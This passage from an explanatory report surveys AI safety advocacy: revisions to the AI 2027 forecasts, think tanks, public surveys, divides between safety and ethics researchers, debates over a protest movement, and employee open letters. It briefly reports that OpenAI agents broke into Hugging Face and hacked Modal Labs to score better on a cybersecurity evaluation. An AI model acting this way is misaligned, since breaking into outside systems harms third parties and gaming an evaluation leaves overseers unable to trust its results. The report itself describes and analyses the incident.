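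Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected to the next stage of the story. As he read it, the team thought superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help but about a year with it, which required research to go 250 times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, implies that if a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/f. A 250-fold gain is therefore impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old pace.

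The project endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that once AI does every research task better than the best human, no task has to wait for a person. Experiments would still need computing power, which Greenblatt thought could be a very important limit. He extrapolated from the gap between average and top researchers and guessed that an AI with much better judgement might get over 100 times more out of the same computers. The argument about speed therefore depends largely on how far that gap can be extended beyond any human, which nobody has measured.

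### A forecast that kept moving

Around the end of 2025, the team moved its dates later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on a Guardian report, told Romanian readers that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and now expected superintelligence around 2034. The team publicly clarified its forecasts the same month. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

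In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons. It was unclear which horizon, if any, would amount to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the curve should bend upwards. The three now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies and extrapolate from that.

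The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. The term means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median estimate for this was about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

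Their main evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, in which the superhuman researcher typically arrived in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a small and unusual set of runs in a model that had just badly underestimated the speedup from AI.

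Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. This counts against the scenario's details but doesn't refute the doubling trend METR found, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic and METR used well-specified tests, on which AI does better than on messy daily work.

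Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and the team also published grades for its 2025 predictions. But revisions are awkward for public debate when the forecast has a year in its title. Anyone who followed only the headlines would have read in January that the experts had backed down and in November that they were terrified. The figure Kokotajlo gave the senators was out of date within six weeks.

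The team has also moved from forecasting into advocacy. *AI 2027* disclaimed any recommendation, but in July 2026 the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox present it as what the team thinks should happen instead. The November update called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. Readers now have more reason to check the team's numbers, although a forecaster can also be an honest advocate.

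### Asking the public

The Ada Lovelace Institute tries to bring the public's views to officials. The Nuffield Foundation set it up with partners that included the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and funded it with £5 million over five years. In late 2022, it worked with the Turing Institute to survey about 4,000 British adults on 17 uses of AI. Most people welcomed AI that assesses cancer risk but worried about driverless cars and autonomous weapons. A general question about whether AI is moving too fast would not have shown this difference.

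In that survey, 62% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. When the two institutes repeated it two years later, 72% said so. They also recruited extra people from groups that ordinary surveys barely reach, including people with low incomes or little internet access, so that they could report those groups' views separately. This gives these groups some presence in the debate, although the researchers still choose the questions.

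The institute's strongest claim to have influenced policy concerns facial recognition. In 2019 it published a survey in which 55% of British adults wanted the government to restrict police use of the technology. In a 2022 legal review commissioned by the institute, the barrister Matthew Ryder called for new legislation, and for police to suspend live facial recognition until Parliament had passed it. The Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025. But the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, in a case backed by the campaign group Liberty, and that ruling gave ministers a separate and more pressing reason to clarify the law.

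### Foresight in Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations writes mainly for EU officials, though it has also tested messages about AI on the public. According to its account of the method, its analysts built a set of scenarios from 25 parameters between August 2024 and April 2025, revising them over several rounds of feedback. In one scenario, published in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI progress runs into practical limits. Businesses need years to customise the technology, check its security and train staff, and investors tire of funding ever-larger projects.

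*AI 2027* follows one path until it forks near the end. A set of contrasting futures instead lets an official check whether a policy would work in all of them, and one missed date doesn't discredit the whole set. But an official who would rather do nothing can choose the future that requires little action.

The two projects aren't independent. The centre's staff exchanged informal comments with the *AI 2027* team and joined a study group with researchers from other scenario projects. Later, Scott Alexander awarded $30,000 to Bengüsu Özcan, whose team at the centre was explaining its scenarios to EU policymakers. In announcing the grant, he gave the encouraging reception of *AI 2027* in the United States as a reason. An official in Brussels who hears similar warnings from both projects should therefore give them less weight than two independent judgements.

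### Debates and opinion pages

The Existential Risk Observatory aims to get human extinction discussed in ordinary newspapers. Otto Barten, who previously worked in sustainable energy, has written for *Time* with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and with PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma. The July 2023 article with Meindertsma called for a pause. In November 2024 Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *Time*, under which governments would agree in advance to stop unsafe training if their AI safety institutes judged that the risk of losing control had become too high. Governments that won't accept a pause today might sign such a treaty, because they wouldn't have to stop any training until the institutes made that judgment.

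The observatory also holds debates. On the eve of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, it helped organise an evening of talks nearby with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. David Wood of London Futurists chaired the discussion. Wood, who helped found the smartphone software company Symbian, has organised talks in London and online since 2008 and presents a podcast with the writer Calum Chace. London Futurists is only loosely a think tank, because it publishes more conversations than research.

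These two groups cost little and can invite people who disagree, since neither has many staff or clients to protect. They also depend heavily on one person's energy and on well-known guests, whose authority they borrow as Medvetz described larger institutes doing, though on a much smaller scale. People who attend a debate on extinction are usually already interested in it. A *Time* article reaches many who aren't, but there is no record of whether it changed their minds. Neither group can point to a law or an official decision that clearly came from its work.

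### The case for resilience

On the day of the AI Futures Project's November update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three computer scientists with a very different programme, announced a new non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

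Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however fast a computer can suggest drugs. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptics are right but should also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They want similar reforms in institutions across society.

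They also want "resilience" at the centre of AI safety. For instance, a hospital with secure software and working backups can survive an attack by an AI that nobody managed to align or contain. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they regard making the models safe as only one of several defences. They complain that some of the industry's fiercest critics share its assumption that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and that these critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology.

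The programme grew out of Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared 12 days after *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its large economic effects to take decades. They argued that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

*AI 2027* answers the argument about slow institutions with a scenario in which the decisive progress happens inside one company in about a year, before hospitals or law firms have had to change. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI can do research itself, including open-ended research whose results are hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had clearly rejected papers written by frontier AI agents, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. METR's evidence of acceleration came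 from well-specified tasks, so both findings can be correct. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will lose their best evidence against an early intelligence explosion, though not their case for resilience.

The public hears this side less. Prospect described the 2025 essay as important but "much less hyped" than work like Kokotajlo's. When a researcher saved copies of the two announcements of 10 November, the AI Futures Project's post had 209 likes and 62 comments, and STABL's had 71 and 9. This comparison is crude, since subscribers to specialist newsletters are a poor sample of the public, but the difference is what one would expect. *AI 2027* is a story with a villain and a date, while institutional reform requires thousands of dull decisions by little-known people. The imbalance is still odd, because ordinary people worry more about jobs than extinction, and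 STABL's research agenda includes the effects of AI on work.

The contest is more even among officials. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the 2025 report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned after vetoing a safety bill. Later that year the state passed SB 53, which adopted several of the report's ideas, including public disclosure of companies' safety practices. Both sides also support disclosure. Kokotajlo has asked for greater transparency, and Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy.

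### Judging a think tank's effect

Downloads, visits and citations are the easiest measures to collect, but the figures grow as people repeat them. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the description of a podcast interview, gave the figure as over a million people who had read the scenario, and Rodriguez and Cox later wrote that millions had. Visits also overstate readership, because many visitors to a long web page leave after the first screen. Citation counts include papers that refute the time-horizon model as well as papers that rely on it.

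In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich studied American debates on subjects such as health care and telecommunications. He found that experts tended to have more influence early in a debate, as Renaissance Numérique says of civil society, but were often most visible near the end, when politicians mainly wanted support for positions they already held. A think tank that measures its success by press coverage may therefore be counting its least useful work.

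When officials name a publication, that is better evidence that somebody important has noticed it. But politicians name the sources that suit them and use other people's ideas without credit. An invitation to testify may also reflect recent news more than the witness's influence. The Senate hearing followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which would have interested senators even if nobody had written *AI 2027*. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, mainly wanted AI developers to face product liability, and that the hearing ended without agreed next steps.

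A change in law or policy is the easiest result to credit to the wrong organisation, though it looks like the most solid. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a joint European laboratory modelled on the physics centre near Geneva. Two weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared her plan for large AI computing centres to CERN. But she had already proposed pooling AI research on the model of CERN in her political guidelines of July 2024, and European researchers had promoted the idea for years before that. The centre may still have influenced the details.

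Influence is easier to trace in the case of California's law, because the report came first and legislators openly drew on it. But the governor had asked for the report and chosen who would lead it. The report could shape what he did about frontier AI, but he had already decided to consider its advice. Barten doesn't have that advantage when he sends an article to *Time*.

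## Ethnography, interviews and literature maps on relations with professional AI safety

Many of the volunteer networks and think tanks that campaign on advanced AI took their arguments from the professional AI safety community and still look to it for speakers, evidence and recruits. Social scientists have studied that community by examining its forums, interviewing researchers and mapping who writes papers with whom. They have studied its dealings with campaigners much less. Most of what outsiders know about those dealings comes from essays by the people involved and their interviews with journalists.

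### How the community passes on its beliefs

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four Princeton colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to a tightly knit community with well-placed members, which she had first noticed as a graduate student at Berkeley. Some computer science professors took grants that freed them from teaching without asking what else the donor wanted to achieve. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, but by 2024 Ahmed thought the community was bigger than ever.

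In their qualitative study, Ahmed and colleagues call the field an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of experts with shared values and methods. They trace the origins of its main ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety itself), then examine four "sites" where members develop these ideas and pass them on.

Forums and career advice draw people into the AI safety community. In the study's opening example, a computer science student worried about AI joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job building language models. The student realises only later that one community influenced most of these decisions. On forums such as LessWrong, readers vote on posts, so newcomers soon learn which arguments the regulars respect. Career advisers then offer them a way to act on those arguments.

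Forecasts turn a shared worry into numbers that others can quote. They also narrow the discussion, because someone who thinks "human-level AI" is a confused idea has little to add to a debate about whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2040. Research papers break the worry into technical problems, such as stopping a system from cheating on its objective, and later papers tend to use the same vocabulary.

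Prize competitions attract outsiders, but the sponsor chooses the question and the judges. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the danger from AI. The size of the prize suggests that the fund was open to criticism, but entrants had to argue on its terms, by shifting probabilities it had already published.

Economists also have forecasts, journals and prizes, so these aren't unique to AI safety. The study makes the bolder claim that a small community has gained a lasting voice in global debate because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and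 that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms. Readers may then mistake a minority view for the consensus. The *Time* figure suggests influence, but it can't show whether policymakers would have decided differently without these people.

Ahmed and colleagues weren't neutral observers. Ahmed had earlier worked for the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors wanted papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere. Contributors reviewed one another's work, which is awkward for a study of insularity. The editors defended this by saying that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the research community even when evidence supported it.

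The study describes the field up to 2024, and the field is no longer niche. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the subject has become very popular in university computer science departments. Members of the old community have also divided over the AI companies, with some working at Anthropic and others protesting outside it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people had a reason to believe in the risk of loss of control besides their friends' belief in it. The study can explain how a belief spread without showing that the belief is false.

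### Safety and ethics researchers rarely write together

Campaigners who want to unite people worried about extinction with people worried about discrimination face a division that also runs through academic research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the division among researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors.

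Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matched safety and ethics keywords that were about safety, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. These two groups made up about 45% and 46% of papers, and fewer than 10% were mixed. In a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random over the same network.

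Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people and could easily collapse. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network and has little to do with safety and ethics. About half of the authors in the network (2,328) also counted as mixed. One keyword from the other field could be enough for that, but the number still makes it harder to see the two fields as isolated from each other.

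*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

Part of that gap follows from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would nearly always be classed as ethics. This objection applies less to the findings on method. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which leaves little room for the people an AI system affects. The studies also drew the boundary between the fields differently. Roytburg and Miller scored papers by their keywords, while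 Silva gave the model written definitions to apply.

These boundaries matter outside universities because companies have written similar ones into their policies. Silva notes that most frontier developers' safety frameworks require action when a model might help with weapons or cyberattacks, or might escape human control, but have no similar requirement for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. The frameworks therefore give campaigners against biased policing much less to hold a company to than they give campaigners against bioweapons.

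Ethics researchers commonly complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. They see this confirmed in remarks like Max Tegmark's, quoted by Silva, that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Safety researchers' usual complaint is that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to carry out. Roytburg and Miller decline to take a side.

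### Shared problems before shared communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two sides deal with each other:

- **Radical confrontation:** each side tries to discredit the other.
- **Disengagement:** people avoid the dispute, often by saying that they only do technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** both sides attend the same events but pursue separate agendas.
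- **Critical bridging:** they set out where they disagree and work together where they can.

All four also occur among campaigners. The Stop AI member who jumped on stage to call a speaker a murderer chose confrontation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* looks more like coexistence, because unions, churches and safety groups could each find one of their own principles in it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging AI safety and AI ethics, and distinguish between bridging communities, worldviews and problems. They recommend starting with problems, because two researchers can study the same flaw in a model without agreeing about the moral importance of people who will live in a million years. Successful joint work may later bring their communities together. Joining communities or reconciling worldviews first would require sociological and anthropological research that hardly exists, especially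 on the ethics side.

They compared 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 safety papers, collected mainly from laboratories and known researchers, to find out whether the two fields shared enough problems. One of the researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and remedies. The fields overlapped on seven kinds of risk, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and models that nobody can interpret. Both fields also study how AI systems learn human values.

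AI ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers want explanations of an AI's decisions to help hold somebody responsible after one goes wrong, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics studies also often involve the people affected, which safety studies almost never do. The wording of safety abstracts has become more like that of ethics abstracts over the years, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may simply be making all papers sound alike.

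Together, the two maps are discouraging for this proposal. If the fields already share many problems and their researchers still seldom write together, shared problems haven't been enough to get them to collaborate so far. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and funding, and want joint conference sessions and mixed panels of reviewers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that money may be driving the conflict and that some aims may be incompatible. They also accept that confrontation can be worthwhile when a compromise would weaken regulation, an argument campaigners often make for confrontation.

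Interviews help to explain why researchers stay apart. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics experts and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Experts of all kinds agreed that the field needed more of it, but technical researchers valued it less than the others and worked across disciplines less often. The main obstacles were time, money and access to participants. Some experts also reported resistance from mentors or institutions, and one interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric."

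Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the two fields together. People already interested in such research were also more likely to agree to an interview, so the sample probably makes the field look more open than it is. Even so, the answers suggest that technical researchers are the experts least inclined to value testimony from people whom AI has affected, which is often civil-society groups' most distinctive evidence.

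### The inside game and its limits

For years most safety advocates took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there. Transformer credits them with several successes. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules. The UK's AI Security Institute inspired similar bodies abroad, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included requirements that advocates inside regulatory bodies had promoted. Inside the companies, safety researchers won computing power for their work.

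Some of these gains didn't last. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He thought some safety people still saw certain AI companies as "good guys", although all of them were in the same race.

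Insiders can reply that outsiders have few lasting successes either. Each approach also depends on the other more than its supporters tend to admit. An official can more easily act on a safety researcher's advice if voters care about the subject, and protesters who want a pause need someone who can explain how to verify one.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that the outside game would damage the inside one. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, was responding in September 2025 to PauseAI's growth, to a forthcoming book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and to signs that MATS was starting to steer young people into movement-building. The argument has five premises:

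1. A mass movement has to commit itself to a few simple demands, and its members regard any change to them as betrayal.
2. Useful safety policy keeps changing because the technology does.
3. Arguments about losing control of AI won't attract a crowd, so organisers will appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and these causes will take over.
4. Politicians will discount public support for regulation if they learn that safety funders helped to organise it.
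5. The press and hostile politicians will blame all safety experts for the movement's worst moments.

The first three premises imply that a movement would soon stop being useful for safety. Leicht needs the last two to show that it would do harm.

#### Changing demands

Leicht's examples of demands that aged badly are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. Leicht also points out that road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Nobody can directly observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

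PauseAI has avoided part of this problem by demanding a pause without tying it to any one model. De Simone said that PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab similarly said that climate groups work on different policies but agree on slowing the rise in temperature. The lab has also argued that social movements are well suited to the issue of AI because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

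A general demand such as a pause can survive changes that would make a technical threshold obsolete, so the first two premises are weaker than Leicht supposed. But somebody still has to decide which training runs would stop and who would check. Leicht's own comparison with Brexit illustrates the danger of leaving such details undecided, since the Leave campaign united people around a single demand and they then spent years arguing about what it meant.

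#### Capture by other causes

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation. He cited the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Rogers replied that many technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects, and that some are "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public. She had more sympathy for people who feared that public involvement would polarise the issue. De Simone shared that fear and thought the answer was a message that appealed to both parties.

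Rogers is probably right about what people can understand, but Leicht's premise concerns what they care about. Some later events support it. Humans First turned conservative within weeks, and the December marchers in London talked about jobs, water and corporate power. But PauseAI's largest recorded jump in volunteers followed a warning about extinction, and the Pro-Human declaration kept its ban on superintelligence alongside principles on work and children.

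Calling this "capture" also assumes that the movement belongs to the safety community. If people join because of their jobs and then vote to campaign about jobs, a union organiser would consider that democratic. Leicht's objection is a good reason for a safety funder to hesitate, but not for the public to avoid taking part.

#### The appearance of astroturf

Leicht's main evidence for the fourth premise is the defeat in 2025 of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced public opposition, and 99 senators voted to remove the measure. Leicht thinks the opposition succeeded because it was plainly genuine, and that the measure's supporters could have dismissed it as fake grassroots support if safety groups had spent the previous year organising right-wing populists.

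De Simone answers that a pause is already popular and that PauseAI US only channels this support. Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race similarly told Transformer that the public needs reminding that it has a voice more than it needs convincing. The random-sample polls support this view of public opinion, since no funder could have manufactured those majorities. The polls don't rebut the charge about the organisations, which often do get their money from a few safety donors. Critics such as David Sacks and The Stanford Review have since made the accusation that Leicht predicted, but nobody has tested whether it makes legislators discount what they hear from voters.

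#### Discredited experts

The fifth premise rests partly on research on radical flanks. Leicht doubted that the public could tell moderate AI groups from confrontational ones, because few people know the field well and many of the groups share funders. Bankman-Fried's downfall had already hurt the reputation of AI safety, and protests usually get more coverage than a financial scandal's links to one research field.

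Rogers credits Insulate Britain's road blockades with helping moderates, but worries mainly about violence. The threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025 and the petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home the following April provided a rough test of whether violence harms moderates. Safety experts still got a hearing in September 2026, when a Senate subcommittee took evidence from the heads of METR and Apollo Research. But the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed Congress in the meantime, and the experts might have been received even more warmly without the attacks.

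Transformer drew nearly the opposite lesson from the petrol bomb. It suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable because a technical community had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition through which frightened and angry people could act politically. On that view, leaving people with a terrifying message and nothing lawful to do is more dangerous than organising them. One attack can't settle this, and the attacker had in fact found the forums of two campaign groups.

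Leicht would prefer narrow groups that represent particular people, such as artists or workers, on the model of Encode, which combined its standing as a youth organisation with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK looks instead to the British abolitionists, a small circle that lobbied Parliament while winning over the public. Their example shows that lobbying and public campaigning can work together. But the abolitionists needed 20 years to end the slave trade and roughly another 30 to abolish slavery, and few people at PauseAI think they have that long.

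### Everyday ties and refusals

Campaigners and professionals argue with each other on the same websites. LessWrong publishes technical research on controlling AI, and its users also argued there about the split between PauseAI Global and PauseAI US. A volunteer can ask a leading researcher a question on LessWrong within minutes, though a sociologist who has never posted there may struggle to get an answer. The AI Alignment Forum is stricter. It admits people whom existing members trust, and according to Transformer, a professional job in the field isn't enough to get in.

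Staff also move easily between organisations. METR began as a project of another non-profit whose founder had worked at OpenAI, and it has hired people from AI companies, grant-makers and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers in the San Francisco area also have friends or partners at the companies they are supposed to scrutinise. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but such close ties make harsh public criticism socially difficult. This may be one reason much of that criticism comes from people like Holly Elmore, who has largely given up on the community's approval. Transformer has ties to this community too, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

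Experts check campaigners' claims mostly informally. For example, readers on LessWrong challenged the claim of certain doom on MIRI's pledge page. Critics who reject the whole premise are less likely to read such forums. The AI researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided conventional academic publication, and one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

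The research that campaigners rely on often lacks outside checks. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. A single person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with such a check could be as high as about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously, but a campaigner who turns one of these papers into a leaflet will probably leave the limitations out.

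Some AI safety professionals prefer to keep their distance from campaigners. Leicht advised funders to dissociate themselves clearly from movement-building, and told established organisations to stay out of it, especially in public. Individual staff at the Center for AI Safety and MIRI signed the Pro-Human declaration, but the organisations did not. Signing as individuals lets experts support a campaign while their employers avoid responsibility for it. It also makes it hard for the public to tell how much of the profession agrees with the campaigners.

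### Employees in between

Staff at the AI companies are hard to place on either side. They know things that campaigners can only guess at, and they can threaten to stop work, as Google's employees implicitly did over Project Maven. But their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the companies they want to restrain.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, to try to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he had felt this breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

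The open letter asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was a much smaller request than PauseAI's. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down, so people who opposed slowing it down now could also sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) stresses this distinction between preparing to slow down and doing so.

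The number of signatures rose quickly, from 1,095 at the three largest companies on the first evening to more than 1,200 at all companies the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The total was 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about the letter on 2 August. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation of the first evening's signatories as a share of each company's staff:

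| Company | Signatories | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Employees who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, since many may not have heard of the letter on its first day. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, among whom the share who signed was far higher.

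The letter is hard to interpret as a staff revolt because its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A junior engineer takes little risk by signing something the chief executive has signed, and the company may benefit from looking responsible while the government does the work. But senior signatories can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the danger, and campaigners can cite their signatures when criticizing them.

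An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", was more confrontational, though it targeted the government. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for military use of its AI. They argued that officials were trying to make each company fear that its rivals would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The cautious rioters in Granovetter's model have the same difficulty. A public list of names shows each employee how many colleagues have already signed, which a private conversation can't do.

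Employees can get heard where volunteers can't, but they have to word their demands so that people who intend to keep their jobs can sign. Jacob Coxon's warning, which he gave as he resigned, was much blunter.

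## Trials of citizen deliberation on AI

Marches and open letters show the views of people who care enough to act. Opinion polls reach everyone else, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. Since 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried giving randomly chosen people time to learn about AI and discuss it before asking what they think. An early attempt was the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. Zhang (2024), whose team organised it, describes it in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* as the first national assembly on AI governance.

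### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. He now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run more than 150 of them. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the aim as finding out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. A poll with a control group has seven steps:

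1. Organisers recruit a random sample that mirrors the population.
2. Everyone in the sample answers a first survey.
3. Organisers assign some people at random to deliberate and the rest to a control group.
4. The deliberators read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
5. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator.
6. The groups put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
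7. Both the deliberators and the control group answer the survey again.

Members of the Belgian panel on AI had to agree on joint messages. In a deliberative poll, each person answers the second survey alone, so nobody has to go along with the group. Stanford holds many of its polls online, where software moderates video discussions among about ten people. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests whether the software can moderate as well as a human in the room, because that would make much larger deliberations affordable.

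The control group matters because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the event. Suppose the organisers poll both groups on whether job applicants should have a right to human review when an algorithm rejects them. Support among the deliberators rises from 60% to 72%. In the same weeks, news about a faulty hiring system raises support in the control group from 61% to 65%. The estimated effect of deliberation is (72 − 60) − (65 − 61) = 8 percentage points, rather than the 12 the organisers would have estimated without a control group.

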